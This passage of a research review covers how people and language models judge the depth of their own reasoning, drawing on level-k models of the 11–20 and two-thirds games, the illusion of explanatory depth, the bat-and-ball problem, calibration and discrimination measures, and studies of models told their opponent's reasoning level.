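where level-0 players pick at random and $\mu$ measures how error-prone everyone else is. At $\mu = 0$ players always choose the best response, as in level-k, and as $\mu$ grows their choices become random. Goeree and colleagues estimated $\mu$ at about 1.86 from the standard game alone. With that value, the formula gives a level-1 player a 34% chance of picking 19 in the Extreme version and a level-2 player a 62% chance.

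They then used their estimates to predict choices in five other versions of the game. On their scale, 0% means predicting no better than assuming that people choose at random, and 100% means matching the observed frequencies exactly. Noisy introspection scored 81%, and the best of four level-k models scored 60%. When predicting what players believed about each other, noisy introspection scored 64%, and all four level-k models did slightly worse than random.

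This explanation might mean that only the economists found 20 obvious. In three versions of the game, Goeree and colleagues asked 72 players how many of the 23 others in the room would pick each box. None of the 216 answers put everyone in the same box. But the players were predicting strategic and non-strategic people together, so a player could spread her answer over five boxes and still assume that anyone who didn't think about the game would take the 20.

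The model's starting point doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' students well. If the 31 students had picked at random, about three would have suggested 20, but 12 did. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, also found that noisy introspection accounts for only about half of individual observations in a related game, where players choose a prize of €27, €30 or €33 and receive it unless their opponent chooses the same one. According to a summary of the paper, another group of players expects opponents to favour the middle, and the same kind of player appears in existing data from the 11–20 game.

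Goeree and colleagues' explanation concerns how strategic players respond, and Wang and colleagues' concerns where they start, so both could be partly right. Neither explains why the starting point seemed obvious.

### Explaining how a zipper works

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a similar feeling by asking people how well they understood everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower.

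Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In two of their studies, the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* replicated the fall with political policies and a much larger sample.

A writer on the website Meaningness tried the exercise with a can opener, and his rating of his original understanding dropped from 6 to 3. He then found that his two can openers worked on different principles. He had used both for years without noticing, because the user does the same thing with each.

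That example suggests where the illusion may come from. A person can use a can opener if she knows what it does and how to turn the handle, so nothing draws her attention to the parts she can't explain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may instead answer the easier question of what it does. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the sound.

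General overconfidence doesn't explain the fall in ratings, because the size of the fall depends on what people are rating. Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that ratings fell little or not at all for facts, procedures and stories. People who don't know a country's capital find out as soon as they try to name it. With a zipper, people can miss the gap in their understanding because they can picture it closing without picturing what the slider does to the teeth.

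Wilson also discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people repeat them. This would lower high ratings but also raise low ones, so on its own it shouldn't lower the average of the whole set. Another possibility is that people confuse what they know with what others know. In one study she describes, people claimed to understand an invented phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to find.

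### Explaining something else

If people lower their ratings because they have found a particular gap in their understanding, explaining how a zipper works should lower their rating for zippers but not for helicopters. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far the average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

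| Experiment | The item they explained | The items they didn't explain | Copied a text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices, 240 people | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| 2: six devices, 327 people | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, nature and politics, 264 people | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who explained one thing reported understanding the others less well too. In the third experiment, the topics included zippers, snow and the effects of trade with China. People who struggled with one explanation probably decided that they knew less in general than they had thought, since thinking about a zipper is unlikely to reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of how snow forms.

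Ratings also fell in the copying group. In the second experiment they fell about half as much as the explainers' ratings, so some of the explainers' drop comes from being asked twice. In the third experiment, ratings of the explained item fell only slightly more than the copiers' ratings. More people seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups, which could have left those groups with unusually reflective participants. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had smaller effects even though more people dropped out.

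Wilson points out that participants re-rated all six items on one page, which may have encouraged them to compare the items. She used a different design, with six explained and six unexplained devices. Ratings of the unexplained devices fell further than ratings of the explained ones. In a second experiment, some of the effect remained a week later, including for devices that participants hadn't seen before.

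A drop in someone's rating is therefore poor evidence that she has found what she was missing. A player might become less sure of her answer of 22 when an experimenter asks her to explain it, yet still not realize that the others could have reached 22 too.

### Ease as a sign of knowledge

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the feeling that a thought comes easily. Gaviria and Corredor review evidence that people use this feeling to judge their own knowledge. When material is hard to process, people study it longer and think they are less likely to remember it. They are usually right, so ease is a sensible cue as long as it is correlated with knowledge.

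The feeling that a step is obvious misleads people when something other than reasoning makes the thought easy. AFT's *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't* gives the example of a driver who feels sure she knows the way somewhere and finds out at the wheel that she doesn't. She felt sure because she recognised the route, but driving it requires recalling the turns and street names, which she hadn't had to do until then.

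Gaviria and Corredor's own experiment gives this account only limited support. They asked 255 students to rate their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure and while memorising patterns of dots and syllables. If people overrate themselves because they judge quickly by how easy something feels, the students with less chance to reflect should have overrated themselves more, but the added demands had no direct effect. In later exploratory analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks overrated their understanding more, and those who did better on a test of reflective thinking overrated it less.

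### The bat and the ball

The psychologist Shane Frederick created that test, and its best-known question shows how an easy answer affects what people expect of others. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Frederick reported that people who had answered 10 cents estimated, on average, that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who had answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Both estimates were much too high, but the people who got the problem wrong thought it was easier than those who got it right did.

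Frederick's explanation is that most of those who answered 5 cents had first thought of 10 cents and rejected it, so they knew that others might not reject it. The people who answered 10 cents never checked that the prices add up, so they had no reason to think that anyone could go wrong.

The estimates alone don't prove this, because people who miss the problem may be more confident in general or worse at predicting other people. An experimenter could test it by having everyone add up the two prices after answering and then estimate how many others would solve the problem. If Frederick is right, the people who answered 10 cents should lower their estimates once they see the mistake.

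### From sums to other people's choices

The same argument may apply to strategic reasoning. People judge how well they know something partly by how easily it comes to them. A player puts no effort into a step she never takes, so that step can't make the problem feel harder. Her conclusion comes as easily as if she had checked everything, and she mistakes that ease for a sign that it is obvious.

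This would explain why a player can be so sure that unreflective people will take the 20. She sees at once that 20 is the biggest number. To doubt that they will take it, she would have to imagine someone who picks 19 without thinking about the opponent, and she has no particular reason to imagine that. It would also explain why a player who names 33 in the two-thirds game may not feel that she stopped early. If it never occurred to her that the others might do the same sum, she doesn't feel that she left anything out, so any confidence rating she gave could be too high.

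The argument also suggests which steps players will expect others to take. The people who worked their way to 5 cents expected fewer others to get there. A player who has to work out that 33 is two-thirds of 50 might likewise assume that many people won't bother, but take for granted that everyone starts at 50. That would fit the level-k assumption that other people stop a step earlier, though players could believe this for many other reasons.

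All of this is inferred from research on devices and sums, and strategic reasoning differs from both. Someone can check the prices of a bat and a ball without knowing anything about other people. A player in the 11–20 game could not have worked out by reflection that only 12 of 31 non-strategic students would take the 20. At most, she could have discovered that she was guessing. The economists had also thought about the game very carefully. Their mistake, if it was one, shows that people can work hard on every later step and still leave the first one unexamined.

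Explanation may also be less useful for exposing gaps in strategic reasoning than gaps in knowledge of a device. Someone explaining a zipper gets stuck on how the moving slider joins the teeth, but a player explaining why she chose 33 only has to get there from 50. Wilson and Marsh used devices to study whether people's sense of how complete their explanations were affected their ratings, in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*. Wilson reports that it helped predict how far the ratings fell. If the same holds in games, a player whose account seems complete to her would have little reason to lower her rating.

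People do sometimes notice that they can't predict an opponent. In an experiment by Halevy and colleagues, many participants accepted less money to avoid a game in which the opponent had no clearly best choice. They had probably looked for a prediction and failed to find one, whereas a player who is happy with her answer has no reason to keep looking.

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because they compared what strategic players assumed with what non-strategic players did. But they didn't ask whether the assumption had felt easy or obvious, so a student who assumed everyone would take the 20 might have considered the alternatives and misjudged them.

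Researchers could test this more directly by asking players of the Extreme game how many non-strategic people will take the 20 and how obvious the answer seems. Before answering, some players would work out what each box could earn, and others would explain how a zipper works. The zipper task is included because Meyers and colleagues found that explaining something unrelated also makes people less sure of what they know. If the 20 seems obvious because players skip a step, those who worked through the boxes should expect fewer people to take it than those who explained the zipper. If both groups became equally unsure and gave the same estimate, working through the boxes would only have made players less confident in general.

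## What confidence ratings measure and what they miss

Researchers can check a player's confidence ratings against outcomes in two ways. Calibration is whether the answers a player rates at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the player rates right answers higher than wrong ones. A player can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Ten answers from two players

Suppose Clara and David answer the same ten questions and each get six right. Clara rates every answer at 60%. She is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone find the four mistakes. David rates his six right answers at 95% and his four wrong ones at 85%. Anyone who checked his four lowest-rated answers would find every mistake. But his average rating is 91%, so he is far too confident.

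Researchers often measure calibration by sorting $N$ answers into groups with similar ratings. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average rating}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

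| Player | Rating of right answers | Rating of wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| David | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |

Clara has the better Brier score, although David's ratings are more useful to someone looking for mistakes.

### Confidence in the steps taken

A player in the Extreme version of the 11–20 game might pick the 11 because she assumes her opponent will pick the 20 to its right. She might be 95% sure that she has read the row and done the sum correctly.

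Suppose he picks 20 with probability 0.4, which is close to the share of non-strategic students who suggested it to their teammates. Since 11 is the best response only to 20, her answer is wrong whenever her assumption is. Her chance of being right is

$$0.4 \cdot 0.95 + 0.6 \cdot 0 = 0.38.$$

If her rating covers only the steps she took, she will say 95%. That is a fair rating of her arithmetic but 57 percentage points too high for her answer. Because she skipped a step, she felt no difficulty there that could have warned her.

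A missed premise always makes ratings too high, but the ratings can still rank answers correctly. Suppose the player also faces a game with a harder sum, which she is only 70% sure of. If the premise again holds with probability 0.4, her chance of being right is 0.28, and she correctly rates this answer lower than her answer in the first game. But if the opponent is easier to predict in the new game and the premise holds with probability 0.9, her chance is 0.63, so she gives the lower rating to the answer that is more likely to be right.

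Good calibration also doesn't prove that she has found the missing premise. If she learned from experience that she is right only 38% of the time when she feels 95% sure, she could start saying 38% without knowing what she had overlooked.

### Whether people know when they are wrong

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested whether people who make reasoning errors are less sure of their answers. They chose 15 tasks that many people get wrong. In one group, 334 people did all 15 tasks. After each task, they used a slider to show how certain they were that their decision was optimal, meaning it would earn them the most on average.

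Only 28% of answers in the main groups were optimal. People's confidence averaged 76% for optimal answers and was still 64% for the rest. The 12-point difference probably overstates how well people recognised their mistakes, because they were more confident in the tasks that more people solved. That would produce a difference even if everyone doing the same task were equally confident.

Comparing people within a task is more informative. Across the 15 tasks, the correlation between confidence and being right ranged from −0.13 to 0.39. It was negative in six tasks, although only two of those correlations were statistically distinguishable from zero. People were overconfident on average in every task.

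Two of the tasks involved strategic reasoning. One was a one-player guessing game like Bosch-Rosa and Meissner's, in which the participant chooses both numbers, and people who got it right were noticeably more confident than those who got it wrong. In the other, participants had to identify which of two payoff tables would earn them more by predicting how other people would respond to the incentives in each. People who got this task wrong were about as confident as those who got it right.

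This is what we would expect from the missed-premise example. The one-player game has no opponent to make assumptions about, so a participant's mistakes must come from her own reasoning, and she may notice that the reasoning is hard. In the payoff-table task, she can compare the numbers correctly without ever considering that the other player will behave differently in the two tables.

Enke and colleagues suggest that confidence is less informative when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. In two tasks where about half of the participants gave the same answer, confidence was almost unrelated to performance. The relationship was positive in three tasks where answers were more spread out, including the one-player guessing game. They could check this idea in only nine tasks and call the evidence tentative. Researchers may expect too much of confidence ratings, since 38 experts who predicted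 the results consistently overestimated how closely confidence would follow performance.

### Doubts that do predict behaviour

Confidence seems to be more informative when people know which facts matter but are unsure what to do with them. In *Behavioral Attenuation* (2025), Enke, Graeber and colleagues ran 31 experiments with 8,200 people. Some of the experiments were strategic games, such as guessing games. Each experiment varied one important number, such as the wage for a task. After each decision, participants stated the chance that it wasn't their best decision.

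In 93% of the experiments, people who expressed more doubt responded less to changes in a number relevant to their decision, such as a wage. As doubt rose from 0% to 50%, the response shrank by a third on average. Someone who is unsure how much harder to work for a higher wage may hardly change her effort. Differences between cautious and confident people explained only part of this pattern, so the ratings also seem to reflect how hard a person found a particular decision. Enke and Graeber (2023) had already found in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that such doubts predict systematic errors in risky choices and economic forecasts.

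These results are good evidence that people have some access to their own uncertainty. But participants rated their confidence that a decision was the best one given the information they had, and the experiments varied facts they were already paying attention to. A player with a mistaken idea of her opponents could therefore truthfully report no doubt.

### Confidence in language models

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it to state a number, by reading the probability it assigned to its answer if they have access to its internals, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated numbers and internal probabilities measure different things. It also notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's internal probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training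 rewards answers that sound confident.

The confidence numbers that models state are the easiest to compare with people's ratings. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models and one human volunteer the same 200 multiple-choice questions. These included sums, spatial puzzles, questions about particular words in well-known books, and questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

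| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| Random guess, always rated 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and rating those guesses honestly. A Brier score also improves when more answers are right, so the best two models may have matched the volunteer's score without judging their answers equally well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right and would have scored 0.143 by rating every answer at 82.7%. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by rating every answer at 70.5%. The volunteer's ratings therefore improved the score much more than Gemini's did. That may partly be because the volunteer had internet access and could tell whether a search had found the answer. One volunteer is too few to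 represent people in general.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of three models from 2024 depended less on a question's difficulty than people's confidence does. The models' ratings also changed when the researchers told them to answer as an expert or a layman, although their accuracy stayed the same. Such ratings are partly guesses about how sure an expert or layman would be.

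### Ratings that are nearly always high

The problem persists in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small reasoning models to solve mathematics problems and rate their confidence in their answers. Fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 50%, and the models gave high ratings to most of their wrong answers.

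The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward of

$$R = z - (c-z)^2,$$

where $c$ is its stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90% and is wrong loses 0.81, while one that says 20% loses only 0.04. The training lowered the calibration error but didn't improve discrimination. The model had learned to choose among a few familiar ratings so that they were closer to its average accuracy, but not to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When it moved to a harder set of problems, its success rate fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

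Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to how the model is trained. It learns only from the ratings it gives, so if it almost never gives a rating of 20%, it has little chance to learn that 20% would have earned a higher reward. They got better results by first training the model on examples with a wide range of ratings. Each target rating was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong). For a question the model solves 20% of the time, the target was 60% for a right answer and 10% for a wrong one. This step improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried.

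Good discrimination might not show self-knowledge, because a model's confidence could simply reflect which questions are hard for everyone. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 leading models and six sets of questions. If confidence reflects a model's own strengths, the more confident of two models should tend to do better. But the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once Moran removed the questions on which all the models agreed. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the models were trying to solve the problems before giving their confidence ratings.

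The models' ratings therefore resemble the reports in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, which were no more accurate than an outsider's guesses. People in the one-player guessing game did better by that standard, since those who were more confident were more often right on the same problem.

### What longer reasoning does to confidence

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps a model notice more of its mistakes. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at its lowest reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest. Some of the improvement over the lowest setting may come from the model getting more answers right.

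*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked separately at questions that models got wrong no matter how long they reasoned. On these questions, longer reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Between the low and high reasoning settings, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for a Claude model. The paper notes that people also become more confident when they have more time to think, even if they don't change their answers.

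*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a larger effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to predict how confident experts had been in statements about climate science. Its overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 percentage points when it could reason briefly before answering. Reasoning made the model overstate the certainty of the science, which isn't quite the same as being too sure of its own answers.

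The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened calibration when confidence was measured by the probability a model assigned to its answer, but improved it in all 16 comparisons when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers.

A missed premise could produce this pattern. Once a model has written down an assumption, its answer may follow almost automatically, so the probability of the answer is little evidence of whether the assumption was sound. If the model starts again, it may assume something else and reach a different answer, which lowers the agreement between attempts. Neither measure would reveal an assumption that the model makes every time.

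What a confidence rating measures also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a rating given before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while one given afterwards is about whether its particular answer is right. The later rating draws on more information, but *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may also reflect how fluent the reasoning was.

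### Confidence in games

No published study appears to have asked a language model how sure it was of its choice in a guessing game or a matrix game and then scored the ratings. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) comes closest. In that study, models played a chess variant in which each player can secretly make a different piece royal, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely it was that the royal piece stood on particular squares.

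In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which also did worst on ConfidenceBench, made 62 captures when it was at least 50% sure that it was taking the royal piece. It was right once. Other models, which Joshi tested less thoroughly, did better, but even the best was right in only 4 of 8 such captures.

The models' mistake was to claim knowledge that they probably couldn't have had. None of the study's prediction methods, including one with full access to the state of the game, reliably beat a guess that treated every piece as equally likely. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were bad at working out where the piece was. The study also tests beliefs about a hidden fact, so it provides little evidence about whether a model notices that it has stopped reasoning too early.

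A model can also be unsure about its opponent and still have good reason to be confident in its move. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing an opponent that played at random identified it correctly only 26% of the time. It still chose the best action with a probability of 0.87, because always betraying is a safe choice against an unknown opponent. Experimenters who ask such a model for its confidence need to specify whether they mean confidence about the opponent or the move.

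### Deciding which answers to check

Ratings can still be useful for deciding what to review. A reviewer with time to check only four answers from each player would find all of David's mistakes, but on average only 1.6 of Clara's. David's overconfidence doesn't matter here, because the reviewer needs only the order of his ratings. Overconfidence would matter if a company let an AI system act without approval whenever it was at least 80% confident.

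A reviewer who has seen enough of a person's past answers can correct that person's confidence ratings. If David has always been right when he says 95% and always wrong when he says 85%, she can reinterpret his future ratings. The correction may fail if he moves on to a different kind of question.

In an experiment by Enke and colleagues, some groups used a betting market in which participants could bet up to 100 points that their own answer was optimal. They bet an average of 64.8 points when it was and 47.4 when it wasn't, so better answers carried more weight. In other groups, participants bid in auctions or voted for their own answers. All three methods improved the group's result most in tasks where confidence followed performance closely, and the average level of overconfidence mattered much less. Results improved considerably in the one-player guessing game, but hardly at all in the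 task with two payoff tables.

Checking the lowest-rated answers first is least helpful for finding missed premises. The player who picked 11 and said 95% would be among the last a reviewer checked. The reviewer could ask her to list her assumptions and rate her confidence in each. If she then gave her opponent a 40% chance of picking 20, the problem would be obvious. This only works for assumptions she can name, so a reviewer should also check some highly rated answers, or compare them with answers from people or models that start from different assumptions.

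## Language models told how deeply their opponent reasons

If a researcher knew how deeply a player expected her opponent to reason, he would know how many steps she should take. With a language model, the researcher can state the opponent's depth in the instructions. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did this with four models in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. They compared the depth each model needed with the depths implied by its chain of thought and by its choice.

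### A different choice for each depth

This comparison works only if each depth leads to a different choice. Zhang and Sarkar criticise a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth. In a simple version, two players each claim part of a pool of ten coins, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. Suppose a level-0 player claims six. A level-1 player then claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player, who expects a claim of four, claims six, so a claim of six could come from a level-0 or a level-2 player.

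If $a_k$ is the choice of a level-$k$ player, the game therefore has to satisfy

$$a_j \neq a_k \quad \text{whenever } j \neq k,$$

up to the greatest depth the researchers want to measure.

Zhang and Sarkar designed a game called Ring 11–20 to meet this condition. Five players sit in a circle. Each names a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, and 3 extra points for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's number. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 20. Players at higher levels expect both neighbours to be one level below them.

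The best response to two neighbours who name 20 is 17, which earns 27 points. The best response to 17 is 14, and the best response to 14 is 11. Going 3 lower is no longer best against neighbours who name 11, because naming 8 earns 18 points, while naming 20 earns 20 and naming 18 earns 21. A level-4 player therefore names 18.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
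| Choice | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| Points if both neighbours are one level below | – | 27 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 26 | 23 |

At level 10 the choice returns to 20, so the researchers left that depth out of their results for this game.

The jumps make it harder to get the right answer without reasoning through the steps. A model that noticed 20, 17, 14 and kept subtracting 3 would name 8 at level 4, which is not the right choice for any level. The other three games lack this safeguard because their steps are almost all the same size. In a version of the 11–20 game with numbers from 50 to 70, the choice falls by 2 with each level. In an auction where both bidders pay their bids, the bid rises by 1 with each level. In a game where two players demand shares of a prize of 20, the demand falls by 1 with each level up to the ninth. A model could work out the first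 step in these games and multiply it by the number of levels.

### When words and choice differ

Zhang and Sarkar base stated depth on the number a model expects its opponent to name, which isn't quite the same as counting the steps the model describes. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, copies that number from the chain of thought without seeing the description of the opponent or the first model's final choice. The stated depth is one more than the level of a player who would name that number, and the played depth is the level of a player who would make the first model's final choice.

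A model playing Ring 11–20 might write that both neighbours will name 11, and then name 11 itself. Level-3 players name 11, so the model's stated depth is four and it should name 18, but its played depth is three. If the instructions described level-3 neighbours, the model predicted their choices correctly and then chose badly. If the instructions described level-2 neighbours, who name 14, its choice was right but didn't follow from its prediction.

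### Results with a description of the opponent

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the required depth ranged from 1 to 10, with 20 attempts at each depth in each game. In one condition, the instructions described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model got no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table shows how often each model made the choice that Zhang and Sarkar counted as correct.

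| Game | Information about the opponent | Sonnet | Qwen | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 with new numbers | Description | 49% | 91% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| 11–20 with new numbers | Past choices | 81% | 90.5% | 90% | 80.5% |
| Auction | Description | 54% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 91% |
| Auction | Past choices | 14% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Demand game | Description | 49% | 83.5% | 88% | 86.5% |
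| Demand game | Past choices | 2% | 1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | Description | 41.1% | 86% | 71.1% | 86.7% |
| Ring 11–20 | Past choices | 61.1% | 64.4% | 65.6% | 55% |

When given a description, three of the models were usually right, even in Ring 11–20. Sonnet was right only about half the time, but was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of attempts in every game. When the required depth was above four, Sonnet usually stopped one step short.

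To find out why, the researchers checked the numbers in the models' chains of thought for wrong best responses, which could carry through the rest of the chain. Sonnet's individual steps were mostly right, but it miscounted how many it needed, so its chains were too short.

The instructions may have contributed to this mistake. For opponents up to level 3, they described the reasoning in words, such as "They assume you are a basic strategist". From level 4, they named the level and explained that each level best-responds to the one below. The wording changed between required depths of four and five, just where Sonnet began to stop short. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of greater depth.

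Stated and played depth were close at every required depth, including where Sonnet was wrong. When Sonnet chose one level too low, it had usually also expected its opponent to reason one level too low. The researchers plot both depths against the required depth but don't report how often the two matched in individual attempts. They also caution that the agreement is an upper estimate, because they could compare only attempts in which both depths were clear, and attempts with confused reasoning are more likely to be excluded. Still, the models seem to have acted on their expectations much more reliably than people usually do in matrix games.

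### Results from the opponent's past choices

Accuracy was much lower in the auction and the demand game when the models had to work from past choices. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that the models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth than at using a description of it. But the scoring may explain much of the drop.

The researchers generated the opponent's past choices with a formula that makes it err sometimes, but less often when the error would reduce its payoff more. They counted only the best response to the opponent's most common choice as correct. A model that maximized its average payoff against the opponent's actual mix of choices would often choose something else.

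In the auction, for example, the prize is 12 and a level-5 opponent most often bids 5. At the least error-prone setting, which the table uses, the formula implies that the opponent bids 5 only about 63% of the time and usually bids higher otherwise. Bidding 6 counts as correct and earns 3.0 on average, but bidding 7 earns 3.9 and counts as one level off. This fits the results, since the models were within one level of the "correct" answer in 77.5% to 89.5% of auction attempts.

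In the demand game, a level-5 opponent demands 15 about half the time and usually demands less otherwise. Demanding 14 counts as correct and earns 5.5 on average, while demanding 12 earns 8.4. The better choice is two levels away from the correct one, which may be why accepting answers that were one level off barely improved the models' scores in this game.

The same problem affects the clearest disagreement between the models' stated and played depth. In the version of the 11–20 game with numbers from 50 to 70, a level-9 opponent usually names 52. A player receives as many points as the number she names, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 less than her opponent's, so her best response to 52 is 50. The models predicted this opponent's choices almost perfectly, which gave them a stated depth of ten. But in 64 of 80 attempts they named 70, the level-0 choice, so their played depth was zero.

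Zhang and Sarkar treat this as a mistake. But by their formula, the opponent names 52 only about 76% of the time, so naming 50 earns about 68.3 points on average, while naming 70 always earns 70. The models may have reasoned correctly about the opponent and sensibly chosen the guaranteed points.

Accuracy was higher when the chain of thought mentioned what the opponent expected the model to do. Sonnet, for example, was right in 40.3% of these attempts and 19.3% of the others. It reasoned this way only 6% of the time. A model that thinks about the opponent's reasoning may be more likely to treat unusual past choices as mistakes and respond to the most common one. But the researchers didn't control which attempts included such reasoning, so it may not have caused the higher accuracy.

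Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, ran a different test of how models use past play. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided over six rounds whether to join a project that became more valuable as more of them joined. In equilibrium, the number joining depends only on the current cost, so the order of the costs shouldn't matter. When the agents' payoffs depended strongly on one another and costs rose steadily, showing them three past rounds cut the average gap from equilibrium by about half, from 11.1 agents to 5.6. When costs jumped up and down, the gap fell only from 18.7 to 14.2.

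Liu and colleagues think the agents were mostly extending trends rather than reasoning about each other. But even when the agents could see no past rounds, the gap was 11.1 for one order of costs and 18.7 for another. The order could hardly have affected the agents then, so some of the differences may be noise.

### Following a depth without knowing one's own

The main limit of Zhang and Sarkar's test is that when the instructions describe the opponent, they also determine how far the model should reason. A person who names 22 in the two-thirds game, by contrast, has to decide for herself when to stop. If a model takes six steps against a level-5 opponent, it can probably reason at least six steps in that game. This doesn't show how many steps it would take without the description, or whether it could report where it would stop.

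Agreement between the text and the choice also doesn't prove that the text caused the choice. A model could choose a number first and then write an expectation that fits it. Zhang and Sarkar say they measured only consistency. In Ring 11–20, the model probably needs some of its written calculations, because the answer is hard to guess. Researchers could test this by changing a number partway through the calculations and seeing whether the final choice changes.

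### How deeply models reason without a stated level

Older models showed little strategic reasoning without such instructions. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in the two-thirds game, which is the usual starting point and takes no steps of reasoning. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* also reports depths between zero and one, lower than those of people in earlier experiments.

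Newer models often reason further, but how far depends on whom they are told they are playing. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the two-thirds game 50 times each against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". Twenty-one of them named clearly lower numbers against AI models than against humans, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models.

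A model that names 20 against people and 0 against other models knows of answers lower than 20. It seems to expect people to stop reasoning earlier, as some of the students in Alaoui and Penta's experiments did. But naming 0 doesn't show that a model can reason through a long chain, because it may remember that 0 is the equilibrium.

Kim uses his own definition of self-awareness, which a model meets if it chooses differently against different kinds of opponent. A player could meet it just by believing that AI models are more rational than people, without knowing anything about their own reasoning. Telling the models that their opponents were "like you" made little further difference, and 13 of the 21 had the same median as they did against other AI models.

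### What models expect from people

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, compared models with people in 16 versions of the guessing game from earlier experiments. Each of five models played each version 50 times. In Nagel's games, every model's average guess was lower than the students' average. The researchers conclude that the models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

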